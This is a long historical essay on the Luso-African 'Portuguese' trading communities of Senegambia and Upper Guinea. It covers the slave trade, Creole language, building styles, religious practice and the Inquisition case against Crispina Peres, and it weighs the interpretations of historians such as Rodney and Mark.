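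The broker normally exchanged the bar, along with other goods, for a slave, a tusk or a quantity of wax, rather than for 22s 6d in money. For one slave Andrade listed a gun, two swords, two bars of iron, a barrel of gunpowder, a case of spirits, two Cape Verde cloths and several smaller items. Together they cost 18,380 reis in Lisbon and 48,500 in Bissau. He valued them at 96,000 in Geba, although his Geba prices add up to 98,000. He also said that buyers often paid only about half of this, because sellers would accept cheaper goods in place of some on the list. The broker's gain depended on what he then received from a ship for the slave, which is not in the list.

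These prices date from about two hundred years after the first stockade at Cacheu, by which time gunpowder and spirits had become much more important. They show how a broker could make money by moving goods upriver, but they are not evidence of what Almada or Bibiana Vaz earned.

### The people they sold

The lançados' main business was selling people. Around 1506 the navigator Duarte Pacheco Pereira wrote that Senegambia and the Upper Guinea Coast together exported more than 3,500 captives a year when trade was in good order. At first most of them went to Cape Verde, Portugal and Spain. By the second half of the century most went to Spanish America.

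Rodney estimates that the Upper Guinea Coast exported about 5,000 people a year between 1562 and 1640. He relies heavily on a 1622 report by the governor of Cape Verde, who wrote that four licensed ships came each year. Each ship was usually licensed to carry between 100 and 200 slaves but took 800, 1,000 or more, with duty paid only on the licensed number. Four such cargoes would total 3,200 to 4,000 people. Rodney then allows for other ports and for non-Spanish buyers.

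Later historians have generally produced lower figures than Rodney's. Linda Newson, who worked from merchants' account books, suggests that Senegambia exported between 2,000 and 3,000 people a year. David Wheat puts the minimum at 43,000 people taken from Upper Guinea to the Spanish Caribbean between 1580 and 1630, or about 860 a year. His figure leaves out smuggling, many poorly documented voyages and every other destination, so the true total must have been higher. Rodney's figure is probably too high, because he extends one governor's account of fraud to nearly eighty years. Newson's range seems the safest for an ordinary year, and Mark finds that it agrees with Portuguese sources from the time. At that rate, 100,000 to 150,000 people would have been taken in fifty years.

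Captives travelled in small coastal boats before they reached the ocean-going ships, and Donelha wrote that it was not unusual to find 200 packed into one boat. Tomás de Mercado, a Spanish writer on commerce, estimated in 1569 that at least a fifth of the captives who left Cape Verde for Spanish America died on the way. Buyers graded captives by age, height and health. In Andrade's time they paid no more than 20,000 reis, about a fifth of the full price, for anyone who was too short or had even a slight defect.

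African courts supplied some of the captives. By 1669, according to Lemos Coelho, the Bijago were selling people accused of witchcraft, and the Biafada were selling convicted witches and all their maternal relatives. In Sierra Leone in the 1590s, such people were still being put to death. Mark suspects that the large slave markets at Cacheu and Guinala help explain the difference, since Sierra Leone had none. The accounts are more than seventy years apart, so the practice may also have changed in Sierra Leone by Lemos Coelho's time. But Almada had already seen at the Casanga court that a king in debt could benefit from a witchcraft case.

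### Flight, defence and raiding

Mandinga raiders came down from the Gambia in war canoes and seized Diola who had gone into the creeks to fish or eat oysters. Almada says that at first the Diola neither ran away nor fought back. Later they killed some of the raiders and captured others, and some Diola began to sell these captives to the Portuguese.

Mark argues that these raids were new and that Portuguese demand for slaves caused them. Pacheco Pereira mentions no slave market on the Cacheu river around 1506, whereas Almada wrote in 1594 that it had more slaves than all the other rivers of Guinea. Pacheco Pereira's omission is weak evidence, since he does not list slaves among the goods bought on the Gambia either. Almada's remark that the Diola were unprepared is more persuasive, because people who had faced such raids for generations would surely have known to run.

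The Bijago turned most fully to raiding. Their elders told Lemos Coelho that the Biafada had driven them from the mainland to the islands, where they learned to fight back and then to attack. They raided the coast from the Rio Grande to the Cacheu in canoes carrying twenty or more young men, and sold their captives to the traders at Cacheu. The coastal Papel, who hosted these traders, feared the Bijago so much that by the end of the sixteenth century they lived in fortified villages.

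The Balanta and the southern Diola protected their villages with palisades and built houses that were difficult to enter. They made weapons and farming tools from iron, much of it bought from the Portuguese, whose trade also put them in danger. With the tools they could grow rice among the mangroves, where raiders had trouble reaching them.

Some captives escaped and formed villages. Almada described one on a point of land near the Rio Grande, where people who had fled from Portuguese and African owners lived together. By 1669 there was a larger one at Buje, the kola market on the Casamance. When Lemos Coelho lived at Casão on the Gambia, seventeen of his young male slaves escaped in a single night and fled to Buje. Many were carpenters, caulkers or blacksmiths, and he considered them worth more than fifty ordinary slaves. He never got any of them back, as the king would not return runaways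 even for a large payment.

The Portuguese also bought slaves at Buje, so its king did not object to slavery itself. Mark sees the king's protection of the runaways as an early sign of solidarity among Africans against the "Portuguese". That may be part of the explanation, but a king with a busy river port also had good reason to keep seventeen skilled craftsmen. Their escape also shows how unreliable a trader's local supplies could be. Lemos Coelho could find timber on Bolama, but he needed men like these to build a boat from it.

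### Did the traders' aims change?

Rodney argues that European traders on this coast adopted African methods "only so as to pick up their profits". The economist Karl Polanyi had claimed that Africans practised "gainless barter", in which they exchanged goods at fixed equivalents, and that Europeans adapted to this system. Rodney accepts that the Europeans changed their methods. They bought kola by the basket, and when they bought a tusk, they pushed a stick into the hollow end and paid only for the length of solid ivory beyond it.

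Africans had used iron bars as a standard of exchange before Europeans did, and European traders turned the bar into a unit for their accounts. In the 1750s the English trader Nicholas Owen recorded that a bar's worth of beads cost him 3s 4d and a bar's worth of knives 4s 6d. If the seller counted each as one bar, following the local custom let Owen make more money by paying in beads.

Much of this evidence comes from English traders and company ledgers long after the first lançados, but it mostly fits what we know of the Portuguese traders. They sold to whichever foreigner paid best, relied on their hosts' oaths to keep their goods safe, and took people as payment for debts. Rodney is probably right about the merchants who dealt regularly with ships.

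The contrast with African traders is much less convincing. Rodney's main evidence for barter without profit is a twentieth-century description of the Diola, who thought it fair to exchange a basket of rice for a basket of groundnuts and dishonourable to profit from it. He admits that the Mandinga traded for profit and had probably done so before Europeans arrived. Other Africans soon bargained hard too. The Sapi at first gave fourteen slaves for a horse, but by the early sixteenth century they gave only six to eight. Pacheco Pereira blamed similar changes elsewhere on poor Portuguese management. Mark thinks it more likely that African sellers had noticed the growing demand and raised their prices.

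If Mark is right, a lançado who spent his life seeking profit was behaving much like the Mandinga merchants he met at Farim, so his interest in money does not show that he had remained Portuguese in outlook.

Rodney also describes the traders as an extension of the European commercial system. This fairly describes what their work achieved, because the captives went to the Americas whoever made the profit, but it is less useful for understanding what the traders wanted. A man who used his profits to feed his in-laws and give his sons a good position in a Papel town would have left much the same accounts as one saving to go home to Lisbon.

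## What it meant to call oneself Portuguese

On the coast, many descendants of lançados, Cape Verdeans and West Africans insisted that they were "Portuguese", and Mark traces their use of the name from the early sixteenth century to the early nineteenth. They and the Cape Verdean islanders, who also called themselves Portuguese, decided who belonged mainly by how a person lived. Trade, language, religion and a certain style of house counted for more than skin colour or birthplace. But a person could have most of these traits and still not count as Portuguese, and many who were accepted lacked one or two.

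### Colour, trade and freedom

People on the coast did not agree about who was what colour. Crispina Peres, the Cacheu trader whom the Inquisition arrested in 1665, had a Portuguese father and a West African mother, according to Cassandra Voices' *Diabolical Healers*, a review of a recent book about her. The papers of her case are in Fontes Historiae Africanae's *Crispina Peres Inquisition Trial* (2021). Witnesses from Cacheu called her *parda*, a word for people of mixed descent. The prosecutor in Lisbon called her *preta*, "black", and a notary recorded her as Banhun on the title page. Peres herself described a neighbour named Chica Bona as a white woman, but we do not know what Chica Bona looked like.

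"White" could mean "free". Mark (1996), in *"Portuguese" Architecture and Luso-African Identity in Senegambia and Guinea, 1730–1890*, quotes the French traveller Gaspard Mollien, who saw only three Europeans in one settlement. The other residents were black or of mixed descent, but people called them whites because everyone who was free claimed the title. Mollien's book came out in 1820, so this is late evidence, but the motive is probably much older. In towns that depended on the slave trade, a free person of African descent had good reason to want a name that set him apart from the captives.

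Newitt, in *Review of "Portuguese" Style and Luso-African Identity*, sums up Mark's view by calling the Portuguese a status group within local societies, whose members traded and lived in Portuguese-style houses. Trade alone did not make someone Portuguese, since Mandinga merchants also traded and grumetes did much of the work on the boats. This difference in status explains why a grumete might speak his employer's language and attend the same mass without calling himself Portuguese. It also means that a successful grumete could perhaps come to be called Portuguese, though nobody seems to have recorded how.

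Gaspar Vaz, the former slave whom Donelha met again at Casão, had several of the marks of a Portuguese. He had been a Christian and a tailor on Santiago, and as a merchant on the Gambia he still spoke Creole. But he now lived as a Muslim and expected to inherit the office of his uncle, the town's chief official, and Donelha calls him a Mandinga. Mark (2018), in *Ransoming, Collateral, and Protective Captivity on the Upper Guinea Coast before 1650*, suspects that Vaz had been a pawn rather than a slave, meaning that his family had left him with the Portuguese as security for a debt and later redeemed him. Alternatively, raiders may have captured him, and his relatives may have paid a ransom. In either case, he could return to an important African family and had little to gain from calling himself Portuguese.

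### The trader-authors

Almada, Donelha and Lemos Coelho left the fullest evidence of how such people saw themselves, because they belonged to the world they described. Horta (2000), in *Evidence for a Luso-African Identity in "Portuguese" Accounts*, calls their position a "cultural duality". He got the idea from a lecture by the historian Maria Emília Madeira Santos about the clergy of Cape Verde, who took part in both European and African culture without blending the two. Almada fits this description well. He often writes as an insider to the region, with phrases such as "our Guinea", but he also writes "our India", as any patriotic subject of the king in Lisbon might have.

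The crown sometimes accepted such men as Portuguese of high rank. Almada became a knight of the Order of Christ, one of Portugal's military orders, and a surviving list of prominent residents of Santiago's capital suggests that he was the first man of mixed descent there to do so. In 1593 the king granted the same honour to Sebastião Fernandes Cação, who lived on the Guinea coast. Cação had seized an English ship in Sierra Leone, killed some of the English, and taken two Portuguese he found on board to prison on Santiago. He needed a papal dispensation from the rule that knights must have "pure" blood, which Horta takes as strong evidence that his ancestors were Jewish, or possibly Muslim. A New Christian living on the mainland, among people the law had once condemned to death, could therefore still receive a knighthood if he was useful enough to the crown.

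Neither Almada nor Cação can tell us what being Portuguese meant to a poor trader on a creek in Sierra Leone. Almada wanted favours from the crown and acted for merchants in Portugal. Knighthoods are weak evidence too, because the king gave them to men who had sought his favour.

The way these writers sorted people is a further difficulty. *"Nações", marcadores identitários e complexidades da representação étnica* (Horta, 2013) shows that they divided Africans into "nations" according to dress, weapons, religion, language and customs. They took some of these categories from European books and others from distinctions that Africans made among themselves. In one manuscript of Almada's treatise, for instance, the heading of the chapter on the Wolof has "laws" crossed out and replaced with "dress". The method produced mistakes. Lemos Coelho listed one kingdom as Wolof although most of its people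 were Serer.

Writers who classified everyone else by visible habits would have classified the Portuguese that way too. The cultural definition that Mark found may therefore come partly from these writers and partly from the people they met. It is unlikely to come only from the writers, because English and French visitors also reported that these people called themselves Portuguese, and some of those visitors thought the claim ridiculous.

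### Where Creole came from

Many of the Portuguese on the coast did not speak Portuguese easily. When the inquisitors questioned Peres in 1667, she answered through an interpreter, presumably in Creole.

Most of the words in this language come from Portuguese, but it has its own grammar. Creole languages usually begin where people with no common language must deal with each other daily. These people borrow words from the most powerful group, drop most of the endings, and get by with short phrases in a fixed order. Children who grow up with this speech then develop it into a full language, with regular ways to express things such as time and number.

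Scholars disagree about whether this happened first on the mainland or on Santiago. The mainland traders' households offered the right conditions. A lançado who knew only Portuguese might live among Biafada or Banhun speakers, with a local companion and a few grumetes who learned enough Portuguese to interpret for him. Their children would have heard this simplified Portuguese from birth and could have made it into a new language, which might then have spread to the islands by boat.

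The argument for Santiago, which the linguist Bart Jacobs set out in a 2010 article, seems stronger. The islanders were already bringing captives from the mainland in the 1460s, some decades before the lançados appear in royal orders. Most people on Santiago were slaves whose families came from peoples with different languages. An enslaved child there had no extended family nearby to teach it Wolof or Mandinka, whereas a trader's child on the Cacheu river could speak Papel with its mother's relatives and so needed a new language less. Lang adds that Creole-speaking African sailors worked on the Santiago settlers' ships before they appeared on the lançados' boats. If he is right, many lançados brought the language, or an early form of it, to the mainland with their crews.

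The similarity between the islands' Creole and the mainland's does not prove whether the language began on the islands or the mainland. Ships sailed constantly between them and would have kept the two alike in either case. The language may also not have begun in a single place, since the same sailors were at home in both.

This dispute also affects what historians call the people. According to *Africa and the wider world*, an article on creole communities, some historians would use the word "Creole" only for the island societies where creole languages emerged. That would exclude the traders of Cacheu and the Gambia, even if they had spoken Creole for generations.

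Speaking Creole did not reliably mark someone as Portuguese, because slaves and grumetes spoke it too, but it did distinguish the trading towns from the villages around them. People who spoke it did not have to give up other languages. In 1686 Capuchin missionaries at Cacheu wrote of "creole" Christians, born in the country, who went inland to buy slaves and served as interpreters. They were valuable to the ships because they could also talk to people who did not speak Creole.

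### Houses in the "Portuguese" style

A house in the "Portuguese" style cost money, while anyone who lived in a trading town could pick up Creole. These houses were rectangular, with whitewashed outer walls and a vestibule or porch, and Mark thinks they helped define the Luso-African community from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century. Jean-Baptiste Durand, a Frenchman whose book on Senegal appeared in 1802, described one as large and white inside and out. Its entrance vestibule was open on all sides, tall palms surrounded it, and the furniture included chairs and wooden stools.

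The whitewash was made locally. John Mathews, an Englishman, reported in his 1788 account of Sierra Leone that builders there used a white clay from the river bed or a soapy earth from Sherbro country. Durand copied this passage, so Mark is wary of treating Durand as an independent witness. Other details suggest Portuguese influence. Francis Moore, who was on the Gambia in the 1730s, called the forked posts *forkillas*, from a Portuguese word, although he was English.

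*"Portuguese" Style and Luso-African Identity* (Mark 2002) links the style with Luso-African wealth and power. According to Newitt, Mark also tries to show that it was African in origin rather than Portuguese, and that it spread from West Africa to Brazil and then to the Caribbean. Newitt is not convinced, pointing out that there is almost no first-hand evidence of what West African houses looked like before the nineteenth century, and no pictures or excavations. Verandas are common in many parts of the world because they keep off the sun, and people whitewash walls against insects and raise floors to avoid damp and vermin. Afro-Brazilians who moved back to Africa in the nineteenth century also brought building styles with them, which makes it still harder to tell who copied whom.

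Newitt's objections are a serious problem for the claim about origins. Mark's *Constructing Identity* (1995) calls the region one of the best-documented parts of precolonial sub-Saharan Africa, but most observers were interested in cargoes and customs, and few described how its houses were built. The most reasonable guess is that builders combined local clay and timber with a plan that suited traders from both places. A porch, for example, would have been useful to a trader who had to receive his hosts' relatives whenever they called but did not want them near his stock.

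Whether the style served as a marker of identity does not depend on who invented the porch. Durand used the phrase *à la portugaise* for a house in Africa, so by his time visitors recognised the type and connected it with people who called themselves Portuguese. The evidence is good for the eighteenth century but much thinner for Almada's time, when a new arrival who lodged in a Biafada noble's household had no house of his own to display.

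### Christians, shrines and tattoos

Priests cared more about religion than about any other mark of being Portuguese, but there were few of them to enforce it. Peres told the inquisitors that her birthplace had no church and that a cleric came only occasionally to say mass. Her parents taught her Christian doctrine themselves.

Sebastião Vaz, the boatswain who had heard Genebra Lopes shouting about her offerings, was born in Cacheu and lived in Vila Quente. In January 1661 he told a commissioner of the Inquisition that all or most of the town's black women, and some of the white ones, kept *chinas*, or shrines, in their houses. The women poured palm wine on the shrines, killed cattle, goats and hens, poured out the blood and ate the meat. Non-Christians came to help with the rites. Baptised women also went to sacrifice at a larger shrine a musket shot from the town. According to Vaz, people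 trusted the chinas more than God and feared them more than excommunication.

Vaz knew the sort of thing the commissioner wanted to hear, and he could not really have known whom his neighbours trusted most. But his account of what people did is believable, because he described what he saw on most days from his own street and gave names and occasions.

People in Cacheu also borrowed from Muslims. The Mandinga wore cords of black and white cotton, which they regarded as holy, and people in Cacheu wore them for their health. Peres had seen them on three women who visited her, including Chica Bona. A Christian of Cacheu might therefore own a rosary, a pot that her Papel neighbours considered a god, and a charm from a Muslim country, and use each for its own purpose.

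The tattooed tangomãos whom Guerreiro described would have gone much further. Some traders probably had tattoos, since so many lived in African towns for decades, but Donelha's definition of the word does not mention tattoos, and there is no good reason to think that most traders had them. Unlike a cotton cord, a tattoo could not be taken off before a priest visited, and it would have shown every Portuguese captain where the trader had been and what he had joined.

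### The Jews of the Petite Côte

Early in the seventeenth century, some of the coast's Portuguese merchants lived openly as Jews. They lived in Porto de Ale and Joala, two ports on the Petite Côte, the stretch of Senegal's shore south of the Cape Verde headland. Mark and Horta (2011) discovered much of this history in the archives of Lisbon and Amsterdam. The community that Portuguese Jews had recently founded in Amsterdam sent the settlers a rabbi. The communities in Senegal included Jews of mixed Portuguese and African descent, as well as African wives, children and servants.

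Portuguese agents of the Inquisition wanted to arrest these merchants, but Muslim rulers protected them. Hosts and strangers usually made such bargains, and the religious difference probably made this one easier, since a Muslim ruler wanted the merchants' goods and had no reason to care whether they were good Catholics. The merchants played only a small part in the slave trade but were heavily involved in an illegal trade in swords, which drew on craftsmen and dealers in Morocco, Lisbon and northern Europe. These weapons affected warfare along the coast and in the Sahel, the dry country south of the Sahara.

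On Santiago, where the governor answered to Lisbon, a suspected Jew was in much more danger. According to Green's thesis on Cape Verde, Governor Corte Real put a goldsmith named João Rodrigues Freire on trial in 1629. The evidence included a letter to his brother-in-law in Brazil, in which Freire complained of living "in this hell", a place too obscure to be on the map of the world.

Cacheu came somewhere in between. Sebastião Vaz testified about two New Christian brothers there, João and Vicente Rodrigues Duarte. The Inquisition in Spanish America had arrested João and made him wear a *sambenito*, the garment that marked a penitent. He then fled to Cacheu, reportedly inside a barrel, and never wore the garment again, and nobody there seems to have made him. Vaz heard about the escape from a pilot who had quarrelled with João in public, so the barrel may be an embellishment. Vaz, who had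 worked on Vicente's ship for three years, said that Vicente seldom went to mass.

The name "Portuguese" covered all these people. In Amsterdam it was even the name of the Jewish community. A merchant at Joala could therefore see no contradiction in being both Portuguese and Jewish, though officials in Lisbon would have called him an apostate. His religion separated him from the Catholics at Cacheu, but they shared a language, a trade and often relatives. At the end of the seventeenth century the French traveller Jacques Le Maire still found Luso-Africans north of the Gambia who kept the Jewish faith of their ancestors.

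### Lisbon's case against Crispina Peres

The Inquisition seldom achieved much in West Africa. Green (2021), in *How an Inquisition trial helped uncover ordinary lives and gender relations*, calls most of its officials there toothless. The case against Peres, which fills four hundred folios, was an exception. Green attributes it largely to commercial rivals who wanted to gain an advantage over her and her husband, Jorge Gonçalves Frances.

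The quality of the early evidence supports him. Pero Nunes, an officer who lived at Farim, reported that Peres had sacrifices made at chinas to keep her husband from going on voyages. A canon present as a witness told the commissioner that he did not believe this part of the testimony and warned him that Nunes had quarrelled with the couple. Sebastião Vaz repeated what he admitted was gossip, that before her marriage Peres had sent money to Buguendo and Sarar to pay for sacrifices that would make Gonçalves marry her.

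In January 1664 the inquisitors in Lisbon ordered her arrest and the seizure of her goods. The officers were to bring her with a bed, clothes and 80,000 reis for her food. Her enemies had denounced her for accepting treatment from local healers, according to the publisher's summary of Green's *The Heretic of Cacheu* (2025). People called these healers *djabakós*, which the notaries wrote as *jabacouces*.

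Peres admitted to the treatments. When she was in a dangerous labour, a woman had tied Mandinga cords round her waist and arms and given her a drink of crushed straw in water. The child was born safely. Later, when her daughter fell ill with tremors that people blamed on the evil eye, a healer named Lontixo brought two pots of herbs, the chinas. Every morning and evening for a month, he and a helper washed the girl in the warm water. Between washings they covered the pots and hung them on the wall. They also poured palm wine into them. Teodósia Gomes, Ambrósio Gomes's mother, had told Peres that she could safely believe in such things because everyone did, and Peres added that this was true. The girl died, and Peres said that her own heart was left small and that she understood that the cords did nothing.

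The main question at the hearing of 22 September 1667 was whether one person could hold both the Catholic faith and a belief in chinas. Peres said that she had never left the faith, that she had always believed in the Trinity and said the prayers of the Church, and that she had believed in the chinas and cords only for illness. The inquisitors answered that this was impossible, because anyone who believes in one God denies all the others, so a woman who believed in idols must have abandoned Christ. Peres repeated that she had thought the chinas were a good thing and asked them to forgive her for the love of God.

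The inquisitors located the offence in what Peres believed and treated the pots as evidence of it. They asked whether she had prayed to the idols, whether she had despised the sacraments, and which god she had had in mind. Peres kept bringing up the sick child. She had stayed away from church for a year because she was ill and swollen, not because she thought the chinas had made mass unnecessary. She agreed that she had believed in them just as non-Christians did, but she was a prisoner speaking through an interpreter and accepting the wording of a question, so her own explanations are probably better evidence of what she thought.

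Saghar (2026), in a review of *The Heretic of Cacheu*, writes that religious life in Cacheu was not neatly divided between Christian and traditional beliefs. This fairly describes what people did, but they knew that some practices were not Christian. Peres said that her parents had forbidden her to do what the non-Christians did, and that Capuchin missionaries had later told her the cures were wrong. Her rivals knew this too, or they could not have used the cures against her. The town still accepted it as ordinary for Christians to use such cures when a child was sick.

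The Lisbon inquisitors did not always know whether a practice was African or Portuguese in origin. Their sentence lists among her "gentile" superstitions a smoke cure made with scraps of clothing, chicken feathers, salt, rue, rosemary and unused wool. Rue and rosemary are Mediterranean plants, and Portuguese villagers also burned or wore them against the evil eye, so some of what the inquisitors condemned as African may have come from Portugal.

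In October the prosecutor asked the court to declare Peres a heretic, confiscate everything she owned and hand her over to the secular authorities, who carried out executions. But the judges found only a "light" suspicion against her faith and cited unspecified considerations in her favour. On 11 March 1668 she stood in a public ceremony in Lisbon, holding a lighted candle, while an official read out the sentence. She had to renounce heresy, take instruction, pay the costs, go to confession at four feasts in the following year, and say a set number of prayers each week.

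The court also ordered her to spend time with people who could teach her Catholic doctrine and to avoid anyone who might lead her astray. In Cacheu that would have meant avoiding most of her neighbours, including the mother of one of the town's leading men. Cassandra Voices quotes Green's view that the healers' importance there reflected the continuing dominance of African political power. The town would still have needed healers during her three-year removal, because Lisbon could not supply other doctors.

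### Two ways to read the evidence

These people can be understood as a third group with a settled identity of their own, neither European nor simply African. Mark's evidence points in this direction. The name "Portuguese" lasted for about three hundred years and linked people from Senegal to Sierra Leone with the Cape Verde islands. Families who used it had their own language and type of house, and they kept using it when their skin was as dark as that of their grumetes. The whitewashed house also suggests a settled identity, because a family could not change it depending on whether a Papel nobleman or a ship's captain was visiting.

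Other evidence suggests that the traders presented themselves differently depending on whom they were with. The Sieur de La Courbe, who worked for the French company that traded on the Senegal, reported in 1685 that they prayed to Allah when they were among Muslims and took out their rosaries when they were among Europeans. Lang doubts that they emphasized their Portuguese ancestry to African rulers. According to the historian Miriam Bodian's review of Mark and Horta's book, the Jews of the Petite Côte behaved as Catholics when they had to. Green argues that New Christians did well in Cape Verde because they were already used to a double identity, having had to be Catholics in public whatever they were at home.

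La Courbe was a competitor and may have wanted the traders to look like hypocrites. But even if he reported accurately, he wrote only that they changed their prayers, not that they stopped calling themselves Portuguese. On this coast, a man could say a Muslim prayer at Casão and still be Portuguese, just as he could be Portuguese and a Jew at Joala. He was useful to both sides because he could get on with each, and that ability may have been a large part of what the name "Portuguese" meant.

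This kind of flexibility was not peculiar to the Portuguese. Mark mentions people in modern Ziguinchor who tell outsiders that they are Diola, but admit to being Banhun to foreigners interested in Banhun traditions. They may be giving each visitor the answer most useful to him rather than lying, while their neighbours know who their grandparents were.

The name "Portuguese" therefore seems to have stayed fairly stable while the behaviour of the people who used it varied. This would fit Horta's cultural duality better than the idea of a new culture with fixed rules. It would also explain why Peres could tell the inquisitors, apparently with complete sincerity, that she had never left the Church.

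Traders on the rivers may have called themselves Portuguese only when dealing with Europeans. Almost every record of someone doing so comes from a conversation with a European or a letter to one. We do not know what Ambrósio Gomes called himself when he spoke to his mother's relatives in Bijago, or whether the question would have mattered to them.

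## What became of the communities, 1650 to the present

By the middle of the seventeenth century, few of the "Portuguese" on the coast had ever seen Portugal. Not many new settlers came, and the children of earlier traders took over the old lançado towns on the Rio Grande de Buba and around the Sierra Leone estuary. The same change had begun even earlier on the Gambia. Rodney quotes Richard Jobson, who reported after his 1621 voyage that most of the people there who called themselves "Portingales" were as black as their neighbours. They lived two or three to a place, and their children took care to keep speaking Portuguese and to keep the name of Christians.

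Some members of these communities had no Portuguese ancestors. By the middle of the eighteenth century, merchants commonly fostered African babies. A merchant asked the family's permission, had the child baptised or at least gave it a saint's name, and took it home once its mother had weaned it, at two or three years old. The child grew up Christian, Portuguese and, as people on the coast used the word, white. Adults could join too. In 1792 Philip Beaver, of the British colony on Bolama, met Francisco Correia, a Mandinga from Geba who had been to Lisbon and had commanded a trading vessel for many years. Correia dressed as a European, could read and write, and knew how to find his latitude from the height of the sun.

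In 1784 a French captain named Lajaille estimated that 15,000 "Portuguese" of mixed or African descent lived on the coast. He described them as poor, proud and mostly employed as middlemen for other Europeans. Mark's article *"Portuguese" Architecture and Luso-African Identity in Senegambia and Guinea, 1730–1890* puts the number at only several thousand. Neither figure comes from a count, and Lajaille may have included the grumetes, whom Mark would leave out.

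### José Lopez and the Royal African Company

The French and English trading companies bought from these middlemen but would have preferred to trade without them, as would some Africans. In 1703 a Susu king travelled about 300 miles to the coast of Sierra Leone to propose that his people deal directly with the English Royal African Company. The brokers were alarmed and in response offered the company's agent stable prices and guaranteed yearly quantities. Rodney thinks nothing came of either proposal.

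In the late 1720s the company's chief agent in Sierra Leone, Walter Charles, tried to end the brokers' control over trade. He told African rulers that if they took over the trade in camwood, a red dyewood, and grew more grain, ships would come without help from the "black white Portuguese". He also vowed that no "white black man" would have a higher standing than the poorest native while he was there.

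His chief opponent was José Lopez de Moura, a grandson of one of the emperors of the Mane, who invaded Sierra Leone in the sixteenth century. Lopez could read and write, and was as devoted to his rosary as to his African charms. He was old by 1727, but he had supporters from as far away as Cacheu. His sister Maria backed the company because she thought it a more reliable buyer than the independent ships. Suphulo, the Bullom king of Baga on the Rokelle river, also backed it, and his people blamed Lopez for the shortage of goods.

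Lopez attacked in November 1728 and drove out the Royal African Company. He put up a notice on a tree at the watering place, promising free trade and safety to ships of every nation, except the company's. Then he forced the king of Baga to eat food placed at his feet. The traders' position had greatly improved since 1654, when those of Port Loko, a town on a creek off the estuary, were petitioning a Mane emperor to stop seizing their goods.

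Most of this story comes from Charles's diary, and Charles had good reason to portray Lopez as a tyrant. But the slave-ship captain John Newton, who had no part in the quarrel, also treated Lopez as the man who chose the local kings. In August 1752 a new king asked Newton for the customary duty and sent a written testimonial from Lopez. Newton paid the sixteen bars, four more than any previous king had asked. That same year Lopez offered to give Sierra Leone to the Portuguese crown.

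Rodney describes traders like Lopez as a class that exploited Africans for its own profit but ultimately served European commerce. Lopez's notice supports this, since he expelled one company to sell to everyone else. It is less clear that he saw himself as anyone's agent. His grandfather was an African emperor and he installed African kings himself, yet he still regarded Lisbon as the proper place to send such a gift.

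### Into the ruling families

On the Pongo river, north of Sierra Leone, the Susu displaced the Baga during the eighteenth century. The Susu traditionally regard Sittel Fernando as the first Portuguese to settle among them, probably around the middle of the century. He married a daughter of the king of Bramayah, and their son became the ruler.

The lançados had never settled in the Sherbro, south of Sierra Leone, but the sons of English company employees rose there in much the same way. Zachary Rogers, an agent of the Royal African Company, married a relative, possibly a sister, of the king of Sherbro. When Rogers died in 1681, she demanded the salary the company owed him, and the camwood trade resumed only after she received it. Thomas Corker, who arrived in 1684, had children with a Bullom woman whom the English called Senhora Doll, Duchess of Sherbro. Their descendants, the Caulkers, were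 among the most powerful families in the country by the end of the eighteenth century.

Rodney argues that their mothers' families were the least of these sons' advantages. The ruling families of the Sherbro and the Susu traced descent through men, so a royal mother gave her son little claim to office. James Cleveland, the most successful of these chiefs, was reputedly the son of a Kissi woman with no connection to a ruling house. These men had property from their fathers, including slaves and boats, and an understanding of European trade that put other chiefs in their debt. Cleveland lent goods to any chief who asked, and if the chief was slow to repay, he sent two or three hundred armed grumetes to attack the chief's town and seize people for the slave ships.

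Rodney is persuasive about Cleveland, but birth seems to have mattered more in other cases. Lopez was the grandson of an emperor, and Fernando's son was the grandson of a king. Ménard found that the Sherbro today count a foreign man's child among its mother's people. If they already did so in Senhora Doll's time, her son belonged to a good Bullom family by birth, even before he inherited any slaves.

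Cleveland behaved as a white man among whites and as a black man among blacks, according to John Mathews, an Englishman who knew him. Later generations of trading families did not necessarily keep this ability. By the nineteenth century, according to Rodney, the Rogers family had become completely African, though its members were still rich slave traders and had married into the ruling family at Cape Mount.

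British and American traders founded another set of families on the Pongo River, which Mouser (2016) describes in *Defining Transnational as a Family Construct*. John Fraser, a Scot, had five children with Phenda, a trader's widow, who ran his business there after he moved to Charleston and then to Florida. Some of the children went to school in England, France and South Carolina. Such families intermarried and escaped many of the duties a man normally owed his mother's brothers. From the 1850s, when the French took control, they married outside the group more often and their ties to local kin grew stronger.

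These families had also largely replaced the Portuguese traders on the river. Mouser lists about seventy-five surnames of people who traded there before 1840, and only one, Gomez, is obviously Portuguese or Spanish.

### Colour and the name "Portuguese"

Mathews reported in 1788 that the leading people on the Pongo called themselves Portuguese and claimed descent from settlers, which he found odd because he could not see "the slightest trace of European extraction" in them. Mark also cites Francis Moore, who was on the Gambia in the 1730s, and Jean-Baptiste Durand as Europeans who took such people's colour as a reason to doubt that they were Portuguese. Durand wrote in 1802 that nearly all the Portuguese in Africa were mulattoes, but very black ones. His remark should not count as a separate observation, because the French priest Jean-Baptiste Labat had published almost the same sentence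 in the 1720s.

Europeans had noticed the traders' colour since Jobson's time, but more came to depend on it. In 1703 an agent of the Royal African Company argued that white men should run even its remote posts, whatever their other qualifications. The Portuguese had been more practical, putting locally born men in charge of places such as Geba and Ziguinchor, partly because these men had relatives among the African rulers. But Portuguese officials could also be contemptuous, and in 1777 one called the Luso-Africans "monkeys".

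Later colonial officials were even less willing to accept that people could be both African and Portuguese. In his review of Mark's book, Newitt notes that they tried to fit even building styles into their racial categories. A whitewashed house with a porch had once helped show that its owner was Portuguese. A French writer, writing in 1909, was impressed by some of the buildings he saw in Senegal but disparaged the Africans who had built them. Mark thinks the writer was trying to explain how people he considered uncivilised could have built them.

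Mark writes that Europeans contested the Luso-Africans' efforts to define themselves, and that the group was gradually marginalised and then merged into its neighbours. Racial classification must have made the name "Portuguese" less useful, because a family gained little by claiming it if the officials it dealt with rejected the claim. But racial classification cannot be the whole explanation, since the traders' commercial role was already declining by the late eighteenth century, long before colonial governments controlled most of the coast.

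### Four different outcomes

The community on the Gambia vanished. In 1731 António Vaz was reportedly worth £10,000 and was related to the Mandinga king of Fogny. He was probably a relative of Bibiana Vaz, the merchant who had led the revolt at Cacheu. Another prominent man, Tomba Mendez, was the son of the king of Barra and a "Portuguese" woman. Later generations lost this wealth and standing. Some of their children moved to the Geba, according to Rodney, and others joined neighbouring peoples and stopped claiming to be European.

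In the Casamance the "Portuguese" of Ziguinchor stayed distinct for much longer. Portugal kept a garrison there, although the town's trade declined during the eighteenth century. From about 1800 the residents owned the land around the town and could sell it or leave it to their heirs without paying the local people anything. African hosts had refused the lançados such ownership for three centuries. The Frenchman Emmanuel Bertrand-Bocandé reported the change in 1849, and Mark knows of no other place except Bissau where residents had these rights.

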